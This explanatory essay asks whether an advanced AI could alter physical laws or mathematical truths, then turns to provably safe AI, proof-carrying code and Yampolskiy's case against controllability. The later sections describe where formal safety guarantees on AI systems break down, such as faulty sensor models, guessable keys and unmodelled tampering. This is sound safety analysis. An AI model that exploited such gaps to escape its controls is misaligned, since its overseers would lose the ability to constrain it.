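# Could an Advanced AI Change the Laws of Physics or Mathematics? What Powers It Is Reasonable to Assume

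## What would count as changing a law

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rest on assumptions about what a very capable system could do. It is often unclear whether they assume that the system must obey the laws of physics and the truths of mathematics or that it could change them. This matters because security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can do. A bank that orders a vault decides whether to expect a crowbar, a drill or explosives, and pays for walls to match. If the adversary could do anything, it could open every vault, and the bank would have no reason to prefer thick walls to thin ones. The same applies to safeguards against AI, and some critics charge that the arguments for catastrophe assume an adversary with unlimited powers.

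A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster. This threshold compares the system with people and does not imply unlimited power over matter. Genewein and colleagues add that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a superintelligence would need a source of energy, as people do, and any heat engine it built would be subject to the same limit on efficiency as theirs.

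### States, laws and theorems

Gravity pulls on an airliner throughout its flight, though someone in 1800 might have thought the aircraft had defeated it. The wings push air down, the air pushes the wings up, and the upward push balances the weight. At a height of ten kilometres the aircraft weighs about 0.3 per cent less than on the runway, and this drop follows from the law of gravity, since the aircraft is farther from the Earth's centre. The aircraft changes the state of the world (how matter and energy are arranged at a given time) without changing a law of physics (a regularity that holds without exception in nature).

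The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen makes the distinction exact in *Laws of Physics* (2023), using a universe of N particles that obeys Newton's theory of gravity. Apart from the particles' fixed masses, its state at time t is a list of their positions, Q(t) = (q₁(t), …, q_N(t)). Each possible list is a point in a space of 3N dimensions, and the history of the universe is a curve through that space. Newton's equations, F = ma together with a force of Gm₁m₂/r² between each pair of particles, determine which of all the curves in this space the particles can follow. An agent made of particles is part of one of these allowed curves. When the agent builds an aircraft, the universe follows one allowed curve rather than another, but the set of allowed curves stays the same.

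Known physics, by contrast, consists of the theories now accepted, which may be wrong or incomplete outside the conditions where physicists have tested them. In Chen's terms, the set of histories that fit a theory is the same as the set that fit the actual laws only if the theory is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* traces the distinction to a 1959 paper by the philosopher Michael Scriven, who held that the laws scientists write down are, with few exceptions, approximations with a limited range. According to Hooke's law, for example, a wire stretches in proportion to the load on it. The formula fails beyond a certain load, but the wire's behavior there doesn't violate any law of nature.

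In mathematics, an axiom is a statement that a formal system takes as a starting point, and a theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by valid steps. Replacing an axiom creates a different system, but the old system's theorems still follow from the old axioms. For example, navigators plotting long flights use triangles on a sphere, whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Euclid's theorem that the angles add up to exactly 180 degrees is still true, because it concerns triangles on a flat plane. A conjecture is a statement that is believed but has been neither proved nor refuted, and settling it changes only what people know.

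### Broken laws and temporary laws

If a law has no exceptions, "breaking a law of physics" is close to a contradiction. Suppose an aircraft hung motionless in still air with its engines off, contrary to every accepted equation. Physicists would conclude that the equations were wrong or that they had missed something holding it up. Any regularity that holds without exception would have to cover the hovering aircraft too. *Could the Laws of Nature Change?* (Lange, 2008) makes the general point that people's beliefs about the laws, and what they call a law, can change without the laws themselves changing.

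A law covers what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen, so a regularity can have no exceptions and still not be a law. Lange illustrates this with gold and uranium-235. Presumably every solid cube of either is smaller than a cubic mile. For gold this is an accident, since someone rich enough might have built a cube that large. For uranium-235 it is a matter of law, because a nuclear chain reaction would have destroyed the cube before anyone could finish it.

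Lange argues that much of physicists' talk about one law giving way to another describes a change of conditions. Physicists sometimes talk this way about the early universe, when the strengths of forces and the masses of particles shifted as everything cooled. But a single law can give two electrons one force of repulsion above some temperature and a different force below it, so the force changes as the universe cools while the law stays the same.

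Lange goes further and argues that temporary laws are impossible. Suppose one law set the repulsion between electrons for the first ten-billionth of a second after the Big Bang, and a different law has set it ever since. Laws also apply to cases that never occur, so the early law implies that two extra electrons side by side today would have repelled each other with one force, while the later law implies a different force. These can't both be true. The argument is open to doubt where it applies the early law to today's electrons, because a believer in temporary laws will want to confine each law to its own period, an option Lange himself raises.

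Sartenaer, Guay and Humphreys reply in *What Price Changing Laws of Nature?* that nothing in the concept of a law makes it unchangeable, and that the main philosophical accounts can all allow for change, though with some drawbacks. Opening the lid of a box of gas does not qualify, because the gas behaves quite differently but the same mechanical laws apply before and after. They consider two ways to understand a real change of law, either as a brute fact with no explanation or as the result of a higher law about how laws change. Neither seems to give an advanced AI much opportunity to change a law. It could not bring about a change that has no cause, and if it used a higher law it would be working with regularities it did not make, as an aircraft does.

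### Summaries or governors

Philosophers disagree about what laws are, and the two main accounts treat an agent who tries to change one quite differently.

On one account, the basic reality is the whole pattern of particular facts, past, present and future, and the laws are its most efficient summary. In David Lewis's version, the best known, the laws come from the system of true statements that best balances strength and simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes how easy it is to get one of these virtues by giving up the other. Chen illustrates this with a world of charged particles. A list of every particle and field value at every point is complete but too long to use, while the statement "things exist" is short but contains almost no information. Maxwell's equations, with a rule for the force on a charge, strike the best balance, so they are the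 laws of that world.

On the rival account, laws govern the universe. Chen defends a minimal version, in which laws are basic facts that govern by limiting which histories of the universe are possible. On this view, an agent cannot change a law, because everything it does, including any attempt to change one, belongs to a history that the laws already allow.

The summary view seems to give an agent more power over the laws, because the agent's own acts are among the facts that the laws summarise. Beebee and Mele (2002), in *Humean Compatibilism*, conclude that on this view there is a sense in which the laws are "up to us". Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, argue for that conclusion more carefully. In a toy example, it is a law that whenever the world is in a certain state, a certain pilot raises her hand shortly afterwards, and this happens three times in all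 of history. If the state had occurred on one of those occasions but she had not raised her hand, the generalisation would be false. Each hand-raising is therefore part of what makes the law true. If raising her hand is up to the pilot, so is the truth of the law, much as the result of an election won by a single vote is up to each person who voted for the winner.

This gives the pilot less power than it seems to, because Loew and Hüttemann conclude only that if an act is within someone's power anyway, they don't lose that power just because the act would falsify a law. This is no reason to think anyone can outrun light. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction, on which people choose some laws merely by doing what they do, but nobody chooses the charge on the electron. The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence, so if the laws are up to a superintelligence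 in this sense, they are up to the pilot too.

The summary view has two awkward features. Loew and Hüttemann admit that it is hard to see how a mere summary could limit what anyone can do, which they consider a serious worry for the whole view. The view can also allow laws to have exceptions. Sartenaer and colleagues describe a Newtonian world in which the law of gravity fails in one tiny region. The best summary of that world is still the law, plus a note about the region. Someone who accepts such looser laws can speak of breaking one without contradiction, but must still explain how an agent would arrange the exception.

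### Lewis on being able to break a law

Lewis addressed the question of ability in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), which disputes the consequence argument, developed by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen against free will. According to this argument, if determinism is true, the laws and the remote past together determine everything anyone does, and since nobody controls either, nobody could ever have done anything else.

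Suppose that determinism is true and that a pilot, cleared to take off at noon, decides to wait. The actual past and the actual laws lead to her waiting. Had she taken off, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different, with a small departure from the actual laws shortly before her decision, perhaps in the firing of a few neurons. He then distinguished two abilities that are easily confused.

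- The ability to break a law is the ability to do something that would itself be a law-breaking event, or would cause one. Flying faster than light would be an example.
- The other ability is to do something such that, had one done it, a law would have been broken.

Lewis claimed only that the pilot has the more modest ability. The departure would have come before her act, and she would not have caused it. The regularity that is a law in the actual world would have been false in the imagined case, so it would not have been a law there, and no law would have had an exception.

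Critics of Lewis who think determinism rules out free will deny that the pilot has even the modest ability. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action would require the power to work miracles. But Beebee also argues that Lewis's own view of laws leaves him unable to rule that power out, and counts this against the view. The modest ability is harmless for a threat model in any case. If Lewis is right, everyone who ever could have acted otherwise in a deterministic world has it, and it does not let anyone choose a law to suspend and then build a machine that exploits the suspension.

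### Four kinds of obstacle

What a threat model needs to know about a proposed feat is what stands in its way.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by logic | A largest prime number | Nothing |
| Ruled out by the actual laws of physics | An aircraft that flies for ever with no source of energy | Nothing |
| Ruled out only by known physics, or by an unproved conjecture | A plate that screens an aircraft from the Earth's gravity; a fast method for solving every puzzle whose answers are fast to check | A better theory, or a refutation of the conjecture |
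| Allowed but difficult | Powered flight, as it stood in 1850 | Knowledge, materials, energy and time |

The line between what the laws rule out and what is merely difficult depends on the difference between laws and accidents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Wright brothers. Suppose that Earth is the only planet ever to have had intelligent life, and that a meteor destroyed all of it in 1900. Then no powered heavier-than-air machine ever flies. If every exceptionless regularity were a law, powered flight would have been physically impossible, rather than something engineers had tried and failed to achieve. Lewis's account is meant to avoid this result, since the absence of aircraft is unlikely to belong in the best summary of the universe. On the governing account, the absence is clearly an accident.

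The line between the actual laws and known physics is harder to draw, because nobody has access to the actual laws except through theories. Saying that a feat violates the actual laws means betting that no later theory will allow it, and the evidence for such bets varies. Conservation of energy, as applied to machines, survived the arrival of relativity and quantum mechanics, so it is a safe bet that the aircraft without an energy source is impossible. The bet against the gravity screen is less safe. General relativity, the accepted theory of gravity, does not allow one, but physicists expect to replace that theory because they have not managed to reconcile it with quantum mechanics. A successor might well exclude the screen too, but until there is one, the screen should be classified as "ruled out by known physics".

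Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on a superintelligence by subject, and their list includes examples from all four rows of the table. The halting problem is a limit of logic, because no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The speed of light is a limit of physics. Whether the puzzle-solving method in the table exists is the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists believe it does not, but this is unproven, and even if they are right, the limit concerns the worst cases, and approximate solutions often do well in practice. Other entries are practical limits, since an experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology allows, and building anything takes time and energy. Genewein and colleagues concede that none of this settles whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. No theorem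 rules out a cure for ageing, but a general list of limits cannot establish whether a cure is only difficult or runs into limits on how precisely anyone can measure and control a living body.

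## Could any machine make a false theorem true?

Some limits of logic can be checked by hand. Suppose a sorter must put a row of five face-down playing cards of one suit in order, and can learn about them only by asking a referee which of two cards is higher. The cards could be in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each question has two possible answers, so six questions can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sequences of answers, even if the sorter chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Since 64 is less than 120, at least two orders must produce the same sequence. The sorter will then rearrange the cards in the same way for both orders, and the result will be wrong for at least one of them.

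The same reasoning gives a minimum of log₂(n!) questions for n cards. For five cards this is log₂(120), or about 6.9, so a method that always works needs at least seven. Seven are also enough. The sorter compares two pairs, then compares the higher cards from each pair. After these three questions, three cards are in a known order, and a fourth is known to be lower than the highest of them. Placing the fifth card among the three takes two more questions, starting with the middle one. The fourth card then goes among at most three others, which takes at most another two. A lucky sorter can finish sooner, since four questions are enough to confirm that the cards were already in order. But the minimum applies to any sorter, so no amount of intelligence yields a method that always finishes in six.

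If the referee turns the cards face up, though, the sorter can read each one and put it into a numbered slot. This takes five steps and no comparisons. The method also works for long lists. Sorting a million different telephone numbers by comparison takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. A clerk can instead drop each number into one of ten bins by its last digit, gather them up in order, and repeat this for each of the other nine digits, which takes ten million drops.

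The theorem is still true because it is about a formal model, a mathematical description that may not match the real system. In this model, yes-or-no comparisons are the only source of information about the cards. The clerk is working outside the model, because reading a digit has ten possible results instead of two. The theorem therefore covers less than it seemed to, and an engineer who relies on such a theorem for security has to check that the adversary can only make comparisons.

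### Programs that check programs

The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem for every program and input. A modern version of the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
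3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops, so H was wrong again.
4. H was supposed to be right in every case, so there is no such program.

The proof makes no assumption about how H works. H could be a ten-line script or a superintelligence, and anyone could build D from it in the same way.

Turing's theorem still allows us to work out whether many particular programs stop. A program that counts to ten obviously does. A program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and stops if it finds any, is only a few lines long, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never stops, because that is Fermat's Last Theorem. A more capable mathematician could settle more cases like this, and sooner. A checker can also avoid mistakes by outputting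 "don't know" for the hard ones. The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so if it is cut off from the outside world, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle we can determine which. In practice this is little help, since 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

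In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can always tell which programs have such a property. For example, a program that could always tell whether another program ever sends an email would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P halts on a given input, one could write a new program that runs P on that input with P's email blocked, then sends one email. The new program sends an email exactly when P halts, so detecting the email would settle whether P halts.

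Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program never sends an email, or a checker that approves only programs with such a proof and so rejects some harmless ones. Proposals to prove AI systems safe depend on this difference between proving something about one program and deciding it for every program.

The logician Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit on proof, his first incompleteness theorem of 1931. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted. The halting problem shows why, at least for systems that prove only truths. If such a system could settle whether any given program halts, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found the answer, which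 would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the system must leave some case unsettled. That case must be a program that never halts, because running a program that does halt provides a proof that it halts.

A stronger system may well prove a statement that a weaker one can't, and mathematicians can add an axiom if they have reason to trust it. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't identify a question that every system must leave open, although the stronger system will have gaps of its own. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding new axioms worth trusting.

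### Four ways to "change" mathematics

Suppose a company announces that its AI has made it possible to sort five face-down cards in six comparisons. The AI might have done one of four different things.

The machine might have chosen other axioms. If it assumes that the first card is lower than the second, only 60 orders remain, and six comparisons are enough because the seven-comparison method can skip its first one. But this is a theorem about an easier task, so it doesn't refute the old one, just as theorems about triangles on a sphere don't refute Euclid's theorems about triangles on a plane.

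It might have changed the notation. If everyone agreed to write "6" for the number seven, the sentence "6 comparisons are enough" would be true, but sorting would still take as many comparisons as before. The philosopher W. V. Quine gives a similar example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if "killed" meant "begat", even though Brutus would still have killed Caesar.

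The AI might have corrupted whoever or whatever checks the proof. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, and someone who tampers with it can make it accept an invalid one. The extreme case is the demon that the philosopher René Descartes imagined in his *Meditations*, a deceiver so powerful that people might go wrong every time they add two and three. Descartes raised this possibility only to reject it later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Modal Metaphysics* explains. Even if everyone were deceived, a six-question method could be right for at most 64 of the 120 orders of the cards, so it would still fail for at least 56. A threat model should still include this power to deceive, since it violates no law of physics or mathematics and people who trust a false proof can be harmed.

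The last possibility is that the AI made the conclusion false even though the axioms, the meanings of the words and the checker are unchanged and every step of the proof is valid. Only this possibility would change logic, and it is hard even to describe, because 64 sequences of answers would have to distinguish 120 orders while each sequence still picked out only one order.

### Whether omnipotence would be enough

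Descartes may have thought that God could make a false theorem true. In letters of 1630 to Marin Mersenne, he wrote that God created the truths of mathematics and was as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as he was not to create the world. He considered the objection that God could then change these truths as a king changes his laws, and replied, "Yes he can, if his will can change." But Descartes also held that God's will cannot change.

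Scholars disagree about what Descartes meant. Harry Frankfurt takes him to mean that mathematical truths could have been otherwise and only seem necessary to human minds. Edwin Curley reads him as saying that they are necessary, but that God could have made other truths necessary instead. Jonathan Bennett points out that in some of the key passages Descartes says only that people should not claim there is anything God cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, in which God never created the possibility of a circle with unequal radii, so none exists. All of these readings concern a being that made everything else, including what is possible, so they give no reason to think that a machine, which is one of the things made, could change a mathematical truth.

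The theologian Thomas Aquinas had defended a more limited idea of omnipotence in the thirteenth century. In *God's Power*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that God can do everything that does not imply a contradiction. A contradiction doesn't describe anything that could be done, so Aquinas thought it better to say that it cannot be done than that God cannot do it. He applied this to the past. God can raise the dead because doing so involves no contradiction, even though it is impossible for nature. But if Socrates sat down, no power can make it true that he never did, because he would then have both sat and not sat.

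Descartes would reply that this makes God subject to a logic that God did not make. The dispute matters in theology, but a threat model doesn't require settling it. On Aquinas's account, even an omnipotent AI would have no method for always sorting five face-down cards in six comparisons.

### Could evidence change logic?

A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who think that evidence can give us reason to revise logic, just as it can with physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine compares human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the whole, people can choose which beliefs to give up. They usually choose ones near the edge, such as a belief about the houses on a certain street, and leave logic alone. But Quine holds that "no statement is immune to revision". His example is the law of excluded middle, by which either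 a statement or its negation must be true. Some theorists had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between this and Einstein's replacement of Newton.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam applied the idea to a different law, the distributive law, by which "A, and either B or C" is equivalent to "either A and B, or A and C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* traces the doubt about this law to a 1936 paper by the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, who proposed new versions of "and" and "or" for quantum mechanics.

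The polarisation of a photon, a particle of light, shows how they work. In the simplest case, one can draw it as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. "The photon is horizontal" corresponds to the horizontal line through the centre, and is true if the arrow lies along that line. The new "and" corresponds to whatever two regions have in common, and the new "or" to everything one can reach by adding arrows from both. Take a photon whose arrow lies on the diagonal. Horizontal and vertical arrows can add up to any arrow on the sheet, so "diagonal, and either horizontal or vertical" is true. But the diagonal line meets each of the others only at the centre, where an arrow would have no length, so "diagonal and horizontal" and "diagonal and vertical" are both false. Joining them with the new "or" also gives a false statement, so the distributive law fails.

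Putnam concluded that "logic is as empirical as geometry". In *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, he illustrates the comparison with a traveller who claims to have moved in a straight line, without turning back, and visited the same point twice. For thousands of years this would have sounded like a contradiction, but general relativity made it conceivable.

Maudlin (2018), in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory*, finds several faults in Putnam's case. One is that the new "or" can be used alongside the old one. Without giving up any law of ordinary logic, a physicist can say that the diagonal photon is "horizontal or vertical" in the new sense but not in the old sense.

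Another fault concerns Putnam's main evidence, an experiment in which electrons pass through a barrier with two slits. With both slits open, the electrons form stripes on a screen that differ from the combined patterns of each slit alone. Putnam argued that classical logic leads us to expect the combined pattern. Maudlin replies that logic alone does not determine any pattern. The earlier measurements were made with one slit closed, and logic places no limit on how the electrons might behave once both are open. Maudlin also rejects the comparison with geometry, because geometry describes space, which experiments can investigate, while nothing physical corresponds to "and" and "or" in the same way.

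Putnam had given up quantum logic by 1994, but the general idea still has defenders. Drozdowska (2024), in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, accepts much of the criticism of Putnam but argues that the failure of the distributive law for quantum propositions is an empirical fact that can bear on which logical laws are adequate.

In *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024), which began as a lecture in 1974, Saul Kripke objected to the idea of adopting a new logic, on the grounds that people need logic to work out what any proposal implies. Someone who never reasons from "all cards have a rank" to "this card has a rank" won't be helped by hearing that all general statements apply to their instances, because they would have to apply that general statement to the one about cards. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, replies that people can still accept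 a logic on evidence, much as they accept a scientific theory. When Williamson was a student at Oxford, some of his contemporaries seemed to give up the law of excluded middle.

The disagreement has narrowed to how far logic can be revised. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that logic as a whole cannot be revised empirically, because revising a theory already takes reasoning. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that Kripke's problem doesn't affect the significant cases of revision.

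Even if Quine and Putnam were right, revising logic would correct our beliefs without changing the facts. If the distributive law fails for photons, it failed for them long before anyone noticed. A superintelligence might find a mistake in human logic, and some accepted theorems might then turn out never to have followed from their axioms. That would be an important discovery, but the AI could not choose which theorems these were.

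The revisions to logic that philosophers have proposed would also leave the sorting bound and Turing's theorem in place. Neither proof needs the law of excluded middle, because the counting argument for the sorting bound compares two finite numbers, and Turing's proof assumes that H always outputs one of two answers. Quantum logic agrees with ordinary logic about statements that can be tested together, and a referee's answers written on paper are such statements.

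### Computing what no program can compute

Turing's theorem would not apply to a machine that worked outside its model of computation, just as the sorting bound did not apply to the clerk with ten bins. Hypercomputation means computing something that no ordinary program can compute, however long it runs. Turing described a machine with an "oracle", a part that supplies correct answers to a problem such as halting, but it was a mathematical abstraction and he gave no plan for building one.

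A more concrete proposal is a computer that takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter of a minute over its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program halts, you would run it on this computer with an instruction to raise a flag if it stops, then check the flag after two minutes. The problem is building such a computer, because its hundredth step would have to take less time than light needs to cross a proton, and infinitely many shorter steps would still remain.

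Another proposal relies on a physical constant whose endless digits encode the answers to the halting problem. Someone would have to measure it with unlimited precision, and known physics gives no way to do so. In a third, an observer falls into a rotating black hole while a computer outside runs for ever. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the observer could receive the result within a finite time, but the computer would still need endless running time and as much memory as the program required. Quantum computers are much closer to practice, but they are not hypercomputers, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate them.

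Whether any of these machines can be built depends on the laws of physics. Turing's proof applies to every program on an ordinary computer, however intelligent. If the laws did permit a hypercomputer, a superintelligence might be the first to work out how to build one, but Turing's theorem would still be true of ordinary programs. The hypercomputer would also have its own halting problem. If it could predict whether any given machine of its own kind would halt, an engineer could use it as the H in Turing's proof, build a D of the same kind, and reach the same contradiction.

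## Arguments about controlling AI that rest on impossibility

If no machine can make a false theorem true, people might be able to use theorems to control a superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Yampolskiy (2020) also appeals to impossibility proofs in *On Controllability of AI*, but he concludes that complete control of an advanced AI is impossible.

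### From a specification to a chip

Suppose a city wants its delivery drones never to fly above 120 metres. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, an AI could write the drones' program, but it would have to supply proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis.

A simple program for the drone might read the height at the start of each second and let the drone climb during that second only if the reading is 115 metres or less. The motors can lift the drone at most 5 metres in a second. Suppose the drone is at or below 120 metres when a second begins. If it climbs, it started at 115 metres or lower, so it ends at 120 or lower. If it doesn't climb, it ends no higher than it started. Since the drone takes off from the ground, it never exceeds 120 metres. The proof would hold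 even if a hostile superintelligence had written the program.

Real programs need much longer proofs, which are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of code. People therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, and not the AI's program or its proof.

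| Link in the chain | In the drone's case | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Never above 120 metres" | People's judgement that this is what they want |
| Code | Climb only from 115 metres or below | Nothing, until a proof covers it |
| Proof | The argument from one second to the next | Logic, given the assumptions about readings and motors |
| Checker | A short program that verifies each step | Logic, if the checker is correct and runs as written |
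| Hardware | The chip, the altimeter and the motors | A formal model of physical objects |

The hardware is the last link, and it has to be strong because it enforces all the others. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run a program only if it comes with a valid proof. They compare this restriction to a law of physics, writing that such a chip could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. The comparison overstates the chip's reliability, because a law of physics has no exceptions. A chip can fail to match its design, and a stray particle from space can flip a bit in its memory without violating any physical law.

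The code is also a problem, because today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose inner workings are mostly too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect people to use networks to discover algorithms, then run those algorithms as ordinary, verified software. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

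Unlike addition, "don't harm humans" has no exact specification. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that there is plenty to do in the meantime, since some valuable requirements are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

Some researchers argue that only a mathematical proof of safety is enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems), which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

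This argument is right that a violation exists, at least within the formal model, but the violation can be hopeless to find. Suppose the drone obeys any command signed with a secret 256-bit key. Nobody can prove that it will never obey an intruder, because an intruder might guess the key, but each guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right. A superintelligence would do better only if there were a faster method than guessing. For most ciphers in use, cryptographers conjecture that there is none but have not proved it.

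### Where the model and the world differ

Many drones estimate their height from air pressure, which falls by about one hectopascal for every eight metres they climb. If the weather raises the pressure by one hectopascal after take-off, the altimeter reads eight metres too low, and the drone can reach 128 metres while its program registers 120. The program ran as written and the checker made no mistake. The theorem is still true because it is about a model in which the reading equals the height.

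This is the main objection to provable safety, and programmers have long known about it. Yampolskiy quotes Donald Knuth's warning to users of a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more radical version of the objection, which Yampolskiy also quotes. Real computers are physical objects, so a proof about one has to assume some physics, and people's best understanding of physics sometimes changes. Goertzel writes that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

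Goertzel is right that the proof would depend on known physics, but a revision of that physics is a fairly remote danger for a drone. New theories have usually agreed closely with the old ones where the old ones had been tested. For a drone flying at 20 metres a second, special relativity corrects Newton's mechanics by only a few parts in a quadrillion, while an ordinary change in the weather moved the same drone by eight metres. The most likely thing to void the proof is well-known physics that someone left out of the model.

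Engineers who use formal verification tend to claim much less for it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to check part of the landing system's design for errors under every permitted input. The check was worth doing, but it could not rule out a faulty transistor or a torn parachute. Even a perfect proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the physical chip matches the design, so someone still has to inspect the chip. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes the technique and wants it among the methods used for safety, but complains that many papers substantially over-claim.

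The most serious threats are the hardest to model well enough for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to reject any order that lacks a proof that the product is safe for people. Such a proof would need a model of what a DNA sequence does in a human body. In 2024 researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and shows how the cells were arranged. Predicting what a new virus would do to those cells would require much more information.

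Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge many open problems, including trustworthy sensors, formal models of tampering, and a general method for treating a physical device as a computation while tracking the errors this introduces. For tampering, they would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, but nobody can list all such attacks without knowing the actual laws of physics. In practice, the list would cover only the attacks that known physics allows and that the designers thought of. An adversary's intelligence cannot weaken the theorem, but it may well help the adversary find places where the model behind it is wrong.

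### Bounds in place of guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose safety proofs that explicitly depend on a mathematical model of the world. Their proposal also requires a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The model has to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

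For the drone, this means replacing exact assumptions with cautious ones. Suppose the altimeter may be wrong by up to 15 metres, and gusts may lift the drone by up to 3 metres a second. The new rule lets the drone climb only when the reading is 97 metres or less, and makes it descend at 3 metres a second or faster, relative to the air, when the reading is higher. At a reading of 97, the drone is no higher than 112 metres, and the motors and a gust can add up to 8 metres in the next second, bringing it to 120. Above a reading of 97, its descent cancels any gust of up to 3 metres a second. The drone loses 18 metres of useful height. The proof now holds in ordinary weather, although a gust of 4 metres a second could still invalidate it.

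For risks too complicated for such simple margins, Dalrymple and colleagues would settle for a proof that the risk stays below a stated bound. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which people have to infer from data. In the *Provably Safe AI* talk, Tegmark likewise asked for "quantitative safety bounds at least", and proposed that the law forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI) without them, as it does the sale of drugs. Drug companies, however, get their bounds from trials on people rather than from theorems.

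A bound is also only as reliable as the model it assumes. If a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, the overall risk could be about one in a thousand. Better measurements might reduce that risk, but a longer or cleverer proof would not.

AI has since removed one of the obstacles. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, the best system they could cite had proved 82.6 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems, and people had needed enormous effort to verify even a small operating system. They correctly guessed that automated proof was about to improve rapidly. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems became able to write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Proofs about software should therefore take much less work.

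Mathematicians have already agreed on the statement of a famous theorem, but somebody has to invent the specification for a drone. "Never above 120 metres" is incomplete, since a drone that hits a wall at 50 metres satisfies it. An AI could help people write better specifications and more accurate models. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model, but not that the model fits the drone.

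### Is permanent control like perpetual motion?

Yampolskiy agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro that tests and good intentions are not enough. He requires control to be 100 per cent safe, because a partial success could still end in human extinction. *On Controllability of AI* uses a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, between two meanings of "impossible". The word can mean that something has been mathematically proved impossible from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims to prove impossibility in the first sense.

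One argument shows that no machine can follow every order. An AI that is supposed to do so could be given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. The proof is valid, but Aquinas's point about omnipotence applies to it, since an order that contradicts itself doesn't describe anything a machine could do. The drone's owner loses nothing if the drone cannot obey this order, and can use a command language that cannot express it.

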